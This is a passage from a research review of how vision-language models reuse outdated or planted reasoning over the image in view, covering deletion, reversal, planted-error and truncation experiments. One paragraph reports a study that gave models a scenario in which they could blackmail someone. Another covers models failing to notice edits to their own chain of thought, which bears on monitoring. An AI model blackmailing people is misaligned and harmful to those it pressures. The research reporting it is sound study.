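|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14.3 | 78.8 | 8.4 |
| Other text, matched for length | +0.059 | 15.8 | 77.1 | 8.6 |
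| The answer span | +0.074 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| All evidence-bearing text | +2.069 | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.5 |

Deleting the text containing the evidence moved the margin about 28 times as far as deleting the answer span. Compared with the length-matched control, it raised the visual update rate by 43.76 points and lowered the prior-answer rate by 62.58 points. The margin moved towards the current answer in all 16 models, by between 0.90 (the base version of Gemma 4 12B) and 3.33 (the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B).

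Fan and colleagues also deleted the evidence-bearing sentences in steps, starting with those that contained the most numbers, option letters and listed words. As they deleted more, the share of trials with a positive margin rose steadily in every model.

If the models had only been copying the closing statement, deleting it should have made a large difference. These results are strong evidence against that simple form of anchoring and fit stale-evidence reuse much better.

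Even so, deleting the evidence doesn't fully restore the models' ability to answer. They had all solved the current image when they saw it alone, but after the deletion they answered it correctly in only 59.5% of trials. Responses that matched neither answer rose from 8.35% to 26.50%, with an increase in 14 of the 16 models. Much of the drop in prior answers was therefore a shift to other wrong or unusable responses. The deletion leaves a string of disconnected remarks, which may confuse a model that has to continue from them even if nothing leads it towards 120°.

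### What the deletions leave behind

The answer-span test is limited because it leaves the answer in the transcript. After the experimenters delete "the answer is 120°", the working still contains "180° − 60° = 120°". The change of 0.074 shows that a closing statement adds little when the full derivation is present, but the test doesn't measure the effect of the statement alone.

The evidence deletion has the opposite problem, because it removes more than evidence. The program deletes a sentence such as "so option B looks right" as evidence because it contains an option letter and the word "so", even though it only names an answer. It treats the number 120 the same way wherever it appears in the working. In the stepwise deletions, option letters count double in the ranking, so some of the first sentences deleted are those that name an answer. Part of the effect that Fan and colleagues attribute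 to premises could come from deleting these repeated mentions of an answer.

Two of the paper's worked examples bear on this, though each is a single case. Kimi-VL Instruct kept the prior answer on a geometry problem when given the full transcript or only the reasoning, but updated when given only the old answer, which supports the paper's account. In the other example, Qwen3.5-9B had already corrected itself. It kept the right answer when the experimenters masked the final statement in its new response, but lost it when they masked every mention of that answer, so the scattered mentions clearly mattered. The paper describes a full set of conditions for comparing reasoning alone with an answer alone, but reports no averages for them.

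Another weakness is that the length-matched control may have removed less text than it was meant to. The sorting rules are so broad that they would label all but a few sentences in a geometry solution as evidence-bearing. If evidence-bearing sentences make up more than half of a transcript, the program runs out of other sentences before it has matched their length. Fan and colleagues don't report how much text each condition removed, so this shortfall may partly explain why the control changed the margin by only 0.059.

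This doesn't rule out that deleting evidence helps by shortening the text, but two other results make that unlikely to be the main reason. Fan and colleagues found that deleting the evidence had much the same effect on short transcripts as on long ones. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) gave eight open models unrelated prose about the history of paper, matched in length to their own reasoning, before they answered questions about pictures. When this filler was in a completed turn, the models' accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of what it was when they answered directly. But Zhang's texts averaged about 300 tokens at most, so the result may not hold for the much longer transcripts that thinking models can produce.

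### Reversing the order of the evidence

Fan and colleagues tried a gentler edit that kept every sentence but reversed the order of the evidence-bearing ones, so that the subtraction would come before the label it relies on. The margin rose by 0.449 on average and in 14 of the 16 models. Reversing the evidence had an effect 0.317 larger than reordering only the other sentences. The visual update rate rose by 5.84 points, and the prior-answer rate fell by 7.55.

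They conclude that a model reuses an organized path from premise to answer, not just a collection of facts. The effect is about a fifth as large as that of deleting the evidence, and it is close to zero (0.045 to 0.104) in the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models.

Reversal also moves the answer, "120°", to the beginning of the derivation, when it would usually come near the end, just before the model continues. A model that tends to reuse the last number it wrote would therefore show a similar change. Shuffling the early steps while leaving the result in its usual place would distinguish the two explanations.

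In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied more general problems with editing a model's reasoning, using four text-only reasoning models. They gave each model a scenario in which it could blackmail someone, then sampled 100 continuations from each sentence of its reasoning. The models often wrote a deleted idea again later. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, but planning sentences stood out when the researchers counted only continuations in which the deleted idea never returned. Inserting sentences written by hand or taken from another model usually had little effect, while sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects.

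The answer margin avoids the problem of repetition, because the software records it before the model can write anything more, but unnatural text is still a problem. No model would write its conclusion first and its measurements last, so a reversed transcript might lose influence just because it looks like a mistake. The large effect of deleting the evidence is harder to attribute to unnatural text, because unnatural edits in Macar and colleagues' study mostly had effects that were too small rather than too large.

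### An independent test with the conclusion removed

Zhang ran a similar experiment on simpler questions. The pictures showed two overlapping shapes, and the model had to say whether one was in front of the other. Each picture had a twin in which the other shape was in front. A model wrote a short rationale about one picture, the experimenter removed the concluding sentence, and the model had to choose an answer with either the original picture or its twin in view. Zhang's measure, the image effect, is

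P(original answer | original picture) − P(original answer | twin)

where the original answer is the one that is right for the original picture. An effect of 100 points means that the answer follows the picture completely, and an effect of zero means that the picture makes no difference.

The image effect in seven open models ranged from 3.0 to 76.5 points without the rationale and from 2.0 to 8.9 with it. Five of the models couldn't reliably identify which shape was in front, so the results from the other two are the most informative. Adding the rationale reduced their image effects from 76.5 to 8.9 and from 62.3 to 8.4. The effect in the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, which reads these pictures almost perfectly, fell from 92.8 to 0.1. Zhang also tested 151 ordinary photographs, mirrored so that left became right, and the average effect dropped from 69.6 points to 3.4.

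However, the conclusion often appeared more than once in Qwen3-VL-32B's rationales, so deleting a single sentence did not always remove it. When Zhang also removed answer headings and trailing conclusions, the image effect rose from 0.1 to 14.1 points. A stricter rule that also removed conclusions in the middle of sentences raised it to 24.2. About a quarter of the influence that seemed to remain after deleting a single sentence came from leftover conclusions. In most of the other models, the stricter rules changed the effect by no more than about 5 points.

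Premises and answers are also harder to tell apart in these questions than in the angle problem. If a model has written "the circle is in front of the square" and the question is whether the circle is in front of the square, the premise is already the answer. In the angle problem, the premise and the answer are different numbers, 60° and 120°, and a model has to derive one from the other.

Removing one premise had little effect in Zhang's experiments. He replaced the first claim about the two shapes with a neutral sentence, kept the picture the same and let six models continue. Accuracy stayed within 3.5 points of its level with their ordinary reasoning, because the models made new false claims about as often. This doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues, because Zhang's models had misdescribed the picture in front of them and could easily do so again. In an image swap, the false premise comes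 from a different picture, and nothing in the current one would lead the model to repeat it.

Zhang also tested six closed models by giving each one its own rationale as a completed response, then asking for an answer in a new user turn. The table shows the image effect on a set of deliberately difficult pictures.

| Model | No rationale (points) | Own rationale, conclusion removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
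| Gemini-4-Argon | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 2.7 |

Three of the strongest current models, Claude, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini, follow the new picture as if their earlier text weren't there. Claude always reasoned privately before answering about the twin, and GPT-6-Astra nearly always did. Gemini doesn't report whether it reasoned. The other three models answered with reasoning switched off, so much of the contrast may come from the chance to reason again rather than from differences between the models. But on an easier set, GPT-6-Astra answered 59 pairs without private reasoning and followed the new picture every time.

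### Why deletion can't isolate commitment

Zhang remarks that a coherent reasoner should follow its own text, so following it is "not itself diagnostic". He treats the loss of the image effect as more informative. But the picture can stop changing the answer even when it keeps its full weight, so this loss does not by itself show commitment.

In the log-odds model from the opening section, suppose that each picture shifts the log-odds by 3 towards its own answer, and that the text adds 8 in favor of the original answer. With the original picture, the total is 11 and the probability of the original answer is almost 100%. With the twin, the total is 5 and the probability is still 99.3%. The image effect has shrunk to less than one percentage point, even though w is exactly 1, because the text brings the probability close to 100% with either picture.

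Fan and colleagues' answer margin uses logarithms, so it has no such ceiling, but in the deletion experiments they measured it only with the current image present. A rise of 2.069 could mean that the text no longer pulls the answer towards 120° (t), that the model again gives weight to the 50° label (w), or both.

If a model recovers after deleting the derivation, that also doesn't distinguish stale-evidence reuse from commitment, because both predict recovery. The models in these experiments have no memory outside their context. If writing out the derivation commits a model to 120°, that commitment can affect the next run only through the written text, so deleting the text removes the commitment along with the premises.

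The experiment provides some evidence against one version of commitment, in which merely having stated an answer makes a model less likely to update on the picture. Fan and colleagues define the answer span and the evidence as separate parts, so deleting the evidence should leave "the answer is 120°" in place. If stating an answer were enough to prevent updating, the prior-answer rate should have stayed high, but it fell to 14.6%. However, the paper doesn't make clear whether the program puts the answer span back after setting it aside to sort the other sentences.

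### After the model has corrected itself

Fan and colleagues also tested whether old reasoning still matters once a model has given the right answer. They used 2,456 trials in which the model had switched to the current answer with the old reasoning in view. The model's context then held two solutions, the old one ending in 120° and a new one ending in 130°. They deleted the evidence-bearing sentences from the new solution, kept the current image and let the model continue. For comparison, they did the same in trials where the model had never seen the old reasoning. The table shows how often the model then gave the prior answer.

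| | New solution intact | Evidence removed from new solution |
|---|---|---|
| Old reasoning in view | 9.81% | 69.01% |
| No old reasoning | 1.34% | 7.17% |

The deletion raised the prior-answer rate by 59.20 points with the old reasoning in view and by 5.83 points without it, a difference of about 53.4 points. The increase was larger with the old reasoning in view for all 16 models. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model can answer correctly while still depending on the old text, because the new evidence has overridden that dependence but not removed it.

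The result can be explained without a hidden tendency that survives the correction. Once the experimenters have emptied the new solution, the old one is the only complete solution left, so the model is in much the same position as at the start of an image swap. The experiment also lacks a control that deletes an equal amount of other text from the new solution.

The table clearly shows that little of the problem comes from a standing preference for the prior answer. Without the old reasoning, the models gave that answer in only 7.17% of trials, even after the evidence for the current answer was removed. For pairs that pass the eligibility rule, nearly all the prior answers must therefore come from the transcript.

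It also suggests how models succeed in updating. In all these trials, the models started with the old reasoning in view and overcame it by writing a new description of the picture. Without the substance of that description, they mostly returned to the old answer, although the picture was still there. The models seem to rely on what they have written whether or not they update, and to update mainly by writing a better description.

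The paper reports conflicting figures for the same layout, and this also affects which trials count as corrected. Here the models gave the current answer in 59% of the eligible pairs, compared with 14.3% for intact transcripts in the deletion experiment.

### Asking again, and asking something new

Deleting parts of a correct solution is artificial, so Fan and colleagues also kept the whole solution and added a follow-up question. In one version, the user repeated the original question. In the other, the model had to double the answer, add one to it or compare it with a threshold. For the doubled angle, a model that uses the current image should answer 260°, and one that uses the old answer should answer 240°. The table compares models with the old reasoning in their context to models without it.

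| New question | Earlier response | Current answer: without → with old reasoning (%) | Prior answer: without → with old reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | Current answer | 54.8 → 52.7 | 0.6 → 1.6 |
| Same question | Prior answer | 56.8 → 16.9 | 0.9 → 35.9 |
| New calculation | Current answer | 72.9 → 54.0 | 4.6 → 4.7 |
| New calculation | Prior answer | 76.0 → 10.8 | 8.8 → 54.1 |

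For new calculations, "current" and "prior" refer to the results that follow from each answer. In the last row, the prior result becomes 45.28 points more common. The paper's main text says it "falls" by this amount, but both its table and the detailed figures in the appendix show a rise.

When a model had already corrected itself, the old reasoning almost never brought the old answer back, but it made new calculations less reliable. Correct results fell by 19 points, and almost none of the errors matched the old answer. Part of this drop comes from having any extra history, since a control with an equally structured but empty history lowered correct results by about 6 points.

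When a model had kept the prior answer, it often carried the error into the next calculation. This matters in practice because a user who asks a follow-up question may get a new number with no hint of where it came from. The result is less useful as evidence about the mechanism, because doubling 120° requires only the old answer, not the 60° label or the rule about straight lines. A model that had anchored on "the answer is 120°" would make the same mistake as one that reasoned again from the old premises. Asking about another quantity that depends on the label would be a better test.

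Accuracy without the old reasoning is also surprisingly low. These models had just answered correctly, their correct response was still in the context, and the user asked the same question again. Yet only about 55% of the new responses matched the right answer, and very few matched the prior one. Some models may have run out of tokens, or the judge may have been too strict. Whatever the reason, the old reasoning can't explain a large share of the responses that match neither answer.

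### Mistakes the models made themselves

Fan and colleagues' test on real errors, which involved no image swap, shows the harm done by old reasoning in all four Qwen3-VL models.

| Model | Corrected with faulty reasoning in view (%) | Corrected without it (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 34.7 | 52.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 20.8 | 46.1 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 42.3 | 61.4 | 19.1 |
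| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 25.6 | 52.0 | 26.4 |

This is the best evidence that the effect matters outside the laboratory, because the models are reacting to the kind of mistakes they actually make. But it is a cruder test than the deletions, because the experimenters removed all of the reasoning and so can't tell which part was harmful.

The table also shows that the old reasoning explains only part of the problem. Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking failed to correct 74.4% of its errors with that reasoning in view and 48.0% without it. If the faulty reasoning never helps a model find its mistake, it accounts for about 35% of the errors that remained when it was in view, and for 28% to 33% in the other three models. The rest would probably have persisted anyway, because the model misreads the picture, can't solve the problem or favors the wrong answer from the start. The image-swap experiments leave out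 most such cases, since a model must first solve the problem with each picture, so they overstate how much the old text contributes when models review their own mistakes.

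## Planting errors in the reasoning text

Swapping the image makes the whole transcript out of date. Researchers can instead keep the same image and insert one false statement into the model's reasoning. In the angle problem, the diagram would show 50° throughout, but the reasoning would already contain "the marked angle is 60°". This design needs no second image and lets the experimenter choose exactly which statement is false.

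The idea comes from research on text alone. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes models that support a wrong answer with further false claims, some of which they reject when asked about them separately. For example, GPT-4 gave 13 as a factor of 9677, but correctly answered no when asked only whether 9677 is divisible by 13. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) extended this to images by giving models a conversation that included a false description of a picture, then asking about the picture. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a user's question assumes something false, for example by asking why an object that isn't in the image is running, and later answers tend to agree with the conversation rather than the image. More recent studies put the error in the reasoning text.

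### One false step in reasoning about a video

*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "textual inertia" for a model's tendency to follow false text over visible evidence, and measures it with the LogicGraph Perturbation Protocol.

They started with 100 questions about short real-world videos from a dataset called STAR. The questions ask what a person could do or will probably do next. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so that models couldn't work by elimination, and kept only questions for which the written reasoning led to the right answer. GPT-4o then divided the reasoning into steps and listed the entities, attributes and relations in each one. It picked one of these elements and proposed five false replacements, each pointing to a different wrong conclusion. The protocol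 plants the replacement c with the highest score:

score(c) = ½ [P_term(c) + P_sentence(c)]

P_term is the tested model's average log-probability for the tokens of the false term, and P_sentence is the same average over the whole altered sentence. The model receives the reasoning up to the end of the altered step and continues from there.

This rule makes the errors believable, but it also favors errors that the model was already likely to make. If a model tends to predict a cup on the table and the video shows a bottle, the protocol will tend to plant a cup. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from the model's existing bias rather than the planted text. The paper reports that accuracy fell but doesn't give accuracy without the planted error, so it is impossible to tell how many wrong answers came from this bias.

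The five tested models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Keye-preview, Keye-1.5 and LongVILA-R1 were trained to reason, while InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL reason when prompted. Each model continued each altered text three times, and a larger language model sorted the responses by how they handled the error. The table gives averages over the five models and errors in the first, second and third steps.

| Altered element | Correct answer (%) | Error carried forward (%) | Error ignored (%) | Error openly rejected (%) |
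|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 44.9 | 85.5 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| Attribute | 63.6 | 62.9 | 36.3 | 0.6 |
| Relation | 58.5 | 72.5 | 26.0 | 1.5 |

No model openly rejected the error in more than 7% of cases under any condition. When models avoided the error, they nearly always described the video correctly without mentioning the conflict.

However, carrying the error forward didn't always lead to a wrong answer. Overall, 55.6% of answers were correct, although only about 26% of responses ignored or rejected the error. The sorting rules partly explain this, since they count a response as contaminated if it gives the right answer but mentions the false item as part of the scene, or wavers between the true item and the false one. Scoring may also contribute, because the paper mentions both a majority vote over the three attempts and a "pass@3" setting, in which one correct attempt is normally enough.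 Keye-1.5 carried the error forward most often (79.1%) and still had the highest accuracy (64.2%).

The position of the error also affects accuracy. When the false entity appeared in the third step instead of the first, average accuracy rose from 39.4% to 56.4%, but the share of responses that carried the error forward stayed at about 84%. Zhu, Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correct text that comes before a late error. If they are right, the effect of additional text depends on whether it is correct, since VisualSwap found that keeping more of an outdated transcript lowers accuracy. A loss of attention caused only by length would lower accuracy in both cases. But a late error also has fewer remaining steps to affect, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

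### Making the model look again

Zhu, Liang and colleagues also tested a remedy that requires no training. At an uncertain point, the model can pause, select a time window in the video and receive its frames. After a correction, the model writes a short factual summary of what it has established, a step called folding. Zhu, Liang and colleagues write in their introduction that folding removes the false text from the context, but in their method section they write that the summary is added to the existing text. The table shows accuracy on entity errors with each part of the remedy.

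| Model and altered step | No remedy (%) | New frames only (%) | Folding only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-preview, first | 36 | 44 | 37 | 47 |
| Keye-preview, second | 35 | 40 | 36 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first | 28 | 32 | 28 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, second | 35 | 41 | 34 | 41 |

Most of the gain comes from the new frames. With both parts, the models openly rejected the error in 19% to 31% of cases, up from at most 3%, but they still carried it forward in 51% to 70%. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

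A system instruction to focus on visual details changed accuracy by at most 3 points. It helped much less than the user's request to look again did in VisualSwap, perhaps because the instruction came before the reasoning and gave no hint that anything was wrong.

### False reasoning and false captions

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, by Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple, tests whether the harm depends on where the false text appears. They studied five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs such as correct answers. They used eight benchmarks. Five cover basic visual skills, such as counting chairs or judging which object is closer (3DSRBench, CV-Bench, WhatsUp and two parts of Spatial-MM), and three are more general (MMBench, MME-RealWorld-Lite and V*-Bench).

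For most questions, the researchers chose a wrong option at random and inserted it into a template. When the question was whether a lamp is above a table, the Wrong-Caption test put "This is an image where the lamp is not above the table" before the question. The Wrong-Think test began the model's own reasoning with a restatement of the question and the same claim about the lamp. Random selection avoids the main weakness of LogicGraph because it doesn't favor errors the model was already likely to make.

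Both kinds of false text lowered accuracy substantially. The paper charts the drops without giving exact figures, but they are largest for false reasoning on MME-RealWorld-Lite and V*-Bench, where several models got almost nothing right. The false content caused the drops, since an empty caption ("This is an image.") left accuracy nearly unchanged and a correct caption or correct opening thought raised it considerably. When the models could answer "I'm not sure", they did so in 0.7% to 8.4% of cases with false reasoning, about as often as without it, so they weren't simply guessing because they had to choose.

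Adding "but I think" after the false reasoning, or a warning that the caption could be wrong, restored much of the lost accuracy. These expressions of doubt also reduced the benefit of correct text. The models therefore relied more on text that sounded confident, without reliably checking it against the image. In the log-odds model from the opening section, an expression of doubt seems to shrink the text's pull, t, whether the text is right or wrong.

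### What happens to the model's confidence

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the false text changed the models' probabilities for the answer letters. If p_i is the probability of option i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when all options are equally likely. The researchers measured the probabilities on the first token the model would generate, before it reasoned any further.

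In two of the models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, false reasoning pushed the probability of the correct letter close to zero, while entropy changed only moderately. The models had moved most of their probability to wrong options rather than becoming unsure. Adding "but" restored much of the correct letter's probability, so the information needed for the right answer was still available.

The researchers then tested whether a model's original confidence in the right answer predicted which questions it would still get right after reading false reasoning. They used AUROC, which is the chance that this confidence was higher for a randomly chosen question the model still got right than for a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 means no predictive power, and 1 means perfect prediction. The values were 0.945 for SpaceR, 0.883 for Video-R1 and 0.805 for ViGoRL-Spatial, but only 0.637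 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker.

An additive pull would produce high values, because strong visual evidence should outweigh a fixed pull from the text and weak evidence should not. The low values are harder to interpret, because the false text may have reduced w, the weight on the image, as commitment would, or its pull may have varied greatly from question to question.

### Answers that contradict the reasoning

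Models sometimes gave the right answer after reasoning that supported the wrong one. In one example, the planted text placed some yellow apples at the top of the picture. SpaceR continued the false reasoning and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then correctly answered "bottom right".

To count such cases, Zhao and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. Many correct answers under Wrong-Think did not match. The models that best withstood the false text also had the most mismatches, even on ordinary questions. People who checked 600 of these judgments agreed with 91.8% of them. In 41 of the 49 disagreements, the judge reported a mismatch where most of the checkers saw none, so the true mismatch rate is probably somewhat lower.

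These mismatches count against a simple version of stale-evidence reuse, in which the answer always follows from the written premises. In some cases the image affected the answer independently of the text. The mismatches also mean that false statements in a transcript are a poor guide to how much the text affected the answer, which is another reason to be cautious about LogicGraph's contamination rates.

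Training a model to keep its answer consistent with its reasoning can make false text more harmful. When the researchers combined a reward for consistency with training on both true and false text, training became unstable and the models tended to copy whatever text they were given. Given a caption that called carrot sticks celery, one such model repeated "celery sticks" in its reasoning and its answer. A model trained on the same mix without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the picture and answered correctly.

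### Is false reasoning worse than a false caption?

A false statement should do more harm when it is presented as the model's own reasoning than when it appears in a caption, if models are committed to their own reasoning. If it did equal harm in both places, the simplest explanation would be that models rely on text in general.

The clearest figures come from a separate task in which models drew a box around an object described in words. The false text described the object as being on the wrong side of the picture. Zhao and colleagues scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The table shows the relative loss of overlap and how often the center of the box moved toward the wrong side.

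| Model | Overlap lost, caption (%) | Overlap lost, reasoning (%) | Moved in false direction, caption (%) | Moved in false direction, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6 | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| SpaceR | 39 | 80 | 57 | 45 |
| Vision-R1 | 13 | 11 | 32 | 33 |
| Video-R1 | 52 | 19 | 70 | 40 |

False reasoning did more harm than a false caption in two models, the caption did much more harm in a third, and the two had similar effects in the fourth. False text therefore did not consistently do more harm when it was presented as the model's own reasoning. SpaceR's large loss does not clearly show that it followed the false reasoning, because its boxes moved in the false direction less often than with the caption, and random movement would take a box that way about half the time.

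The planted reasoning also made a stronger claim than the caption. The caption said that the image featured "an object" on one side, which may be true of some other object, while the reasoning said that the object to focus on was there. In the multiple-choice tests the wording was closer, but the caption came before the question and the reasoning came after it, immediately before the model continued. Any difference in their effects could therefore come from their position as well as from who appeared to have written them.

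A training experiment gives better evidence that models treat captions and reasoning differently. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a set of questions, 40% of which came with a true or false caption or opening thought, in equal proportions. After training, false captions did little harm, but false reasoning still did considerably more. They suggest that models treat a caption as optional background but tend strongly to continue a line of reasoning once it has begun. They also warn that results varied greatly between training runs, sometimes by more than the effect of the training data.

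A model may also follow a caption because it misinterprets the task. When a prompt began "This is an image with zero bananas", Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four bananas, noted the contradiction and concluded that the question was a logic puzzle in which it had to accept the premise. It therefore answered zero, but not because it was sticking to an earlier conclusion.

Research on text alone shows more consistently that models are less likely to correct errors in their own turn. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that 14 models without reasoning training corrected an error there 64.5% less often, on average, than the same error in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%. A similar sentence had almost no effect in VisualSwap, possibly because the models there had to return to the image, while Tsui's models could find the error by rereading the text.

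### Does planted text count as the model's own?

A natural objection to this design is that the model did not infer from the diagram that the angle was 60°. Because that statement was planted, the test may not show whether the model sticks to its own conclusions.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because a language model keeps no separate record of which words it wrote. Given the same image and text, it computes the same probabilities whoever wrote the text. The words themselves can still differ, since an experimenter may write a sentence that the model would never have written.

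*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large open reasoning models notice such changes. The researchers gave the models text-only problems with completed reasoning, which they had altered in half the cases. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. When told that someone might have changed the text, they usually did only slightly better, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing or another model had written all of it. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own.

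The models therefore usually don't mention planted text, and plausible errors are particularly hard for them to spot. When they were told that their reasoning contained an extra sentence, they found an irrelevant one about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one benchmark. But when they were tested on whether they noticed an insertion, their accuracy fell well below chance if the added sentence was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous steps. A false reading of a diagram is closer to this second kind of sentence. However, the experiments used no images, and a model could give an edited sentence less weight without reporting the edit.

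LogicGraph probably planted its errors in reasoning that most of the tested models had not written. When Zhu, Liang and colleagues selected texts in which the false word appeared exactly twice, they got the same number of texts for all five models (19 for entity errors in the first step, for example), which would be unlikely if each model had continued its own reasoning. If Napa and colleagues' findings carry over to images, using shared text may matter little for detection. It could still weaken the effect, as Macar and colleagues' results with inserted sentences suggest.

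### How the effects compare with self-written reasoning

Models answered correctly 55.6% of the time after one planted false step in LogicGraph, but 14.3% of the time when they continued their own full transcript after Fan and colleagues swapped the image. The tasks, models and scoring all differ, so the gap does not measure how much more strongly self-written reasoning influences a model. A lower score after the image swaps is still unsurprising, because the full transcript repeats the false reading of the image and derives an answer from it, whereas a planted error stands alone and may conflict with true statements around it.

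Text-only models recover from isolated errors much more reliably. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct solutions written by nine reasoning models and altered one step at a time, for instance by inserting a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued each of its own altered solutions eight times. In most conditions, most continuations were correct for nearly all problems, although early errors did more harm and smaller models recovered less well. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" were central to recovery.

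A reasoning model can therefore still reach the right answer after a single false step. The models in that study could find the contradiction in the written problem or in their own earlier steps, while a vision-language model may have to find it in the image. This could explain why the video models recovered less often, but they were also different models working on less clear-cut questions.

Planted errors show that text can outweigh an image that stays in view, even when the wrong option in the text was chosen at random. They are weaker evidence of which part of the text is responsible, because the planted statement is often the answer itself, as in Zhang's questions about overlapping shapes. A cleaner test would plant the false 70° label from the opening section in one run and only "the answer is 110°" in another, then compare how often the model answers 110°. LogicGraph comes closer to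 this than the caption tests do, since its false step can be some distance from the conclusion, but it reports only whether the final answer was right, not whether the wrong answers were the ones the false step implied.

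## Tracking the answer while the reasoning is written

Planting an error at a chosen point in a model's reasoning shows how the model responds to it, but doesn't show when the model settles on an answer by itself. To find that out, researchers let the model finish its reasoning without changing the text or the image. They then cut the text off after each step and force the model to answer from each partial version.

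Suppose the diagram in the angle problem shows 50° throughout and the question lists four options, including 130° and 120°. The software gives the model the image, the question and the first t steps of the reasoning, adds "Answer:", and records the model's probability for each option letter. It then divides each probability by the sum of the four, so that they add up to one. Repeating this from t = 0 (no reasoning) to the last step gives a curve for each option.

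If 120° leads at t = 0 and stays ahead, the model preferred it before writing anything, and the reasoning may only reflect that preference. If 130° leads until the model writes "the marked angle is 60°" and 120° leads from then on, that sentence probably changed the answer.

### Answers that settle early

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of 18 open-weight models as they reasoned. Twelve are instruct models and six are thinking models, all from the Qwen and InternVL families. The multiple-choice questions came from MathVerse (436 problems), the physics benchmark PhyX (1,000) and ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures (2,017). For MathVerse and PhyX, the main tests used the versions with the most information in the text, so the picture mattered less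 than it does in VisualSwap. Each model wrote at most five short reasoning steps.

The probability of the right option rose from step to step when the final answer was right and fell when it was wrong. In the wrong cases, the probability of the chosen option stayed high or rose. The right and wrong cases separated early. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call this answer inertia, meaning that models settle on an answer early and later steps mostly reinforce it.

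Part of the pattern results from grouping the curves by final answer. The groups had to end apart regardless of what happened earlier, so only their early separation is informative.

A more direct measure is the step from which a model's answer no longer changes. Without the five-step limit, Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct reached this point after an average of 1.3 steps when it was right and 1.9 when it was wrong. It had settled on at least half of its right answers before writing anything. The thinking version took an average of 4.8 steps when it was right and 2.9 when it was wrong, with medians of 6 and 1. This suggests that its right answers tended to come from the reasoning, while about half of its wrong ones were in place by the first step.

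### Net gain

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also measured how often reasoning corrects a first answer and how often it spoils one:

net gain = (wrong → right) / (all initially wrong) − (right → wrong) / (all initially right)

The result is 1 if reasoning corrects every wrong answer and keeps every correct one, and −1 if it corrects no wrong answers and makes every correct one wrong. The table gives the counts for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the text-heavy version of MathVerse.

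| Before reasoning → after reasoning | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 242 | 122 |
| Right → wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong → right | 96 | 185 |
| Wrong → wrong | 68 | 124 |

The instruct model started with 164 wrong answers and 272 right ones, so its net gain is 96/164 − 30/272 = 0.585 − 0.110, or about 0.48. The thinking model started with 309 wrong and 127 right, so its net gain is 185/309 − 5/127 = 0.599 − 0.039, or about 0.56. Thinking models had larger net gains overall, especially in the Qwen3-VL family.

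The truncation curves, which plot accuracy against the amount of reasoning kept, fit this result. Accuracy after t steps is

Acc(t) = (1/N) Σ 1[most probable option for question i after t steps = right option]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. On MathVerse, the thinking models' accuracy climbed steadily as they kept more of their reasoning. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues describe the instruct models' curves as nearly flat, although the counts above show the 8B model rising from 62% to 78%. On ScienceQA, most models were already accurate at the start and changed little.

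These results are good evidence that written reasoning doesn't generally make a model inflexible. The thinking model changed 185 first answers from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong. But it corrected almost the same share of its initial errors as the instruct model did (60% and 59%). It had more errors to correct because its first answers were right only 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Across all five versions of MathVerse, the thinking model corrected 49% to 60% of its initial errors and the instruct model 47% to 60%. The models differed more clearly in how often they changed right answers to wrong ones, which the thinking model did for 4% to 15% of its right answers and the instruct model for 11% to 31%.

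Reasoning also helped this pair less when the picture contained the whole problem. Net gain fell to 0.35 for the thinking model and 0.21 for the instruct model. The paper's main text describes instruct models as gaining most in this setting, which doesn't match these counts.

### The sentence that overturns a right answer

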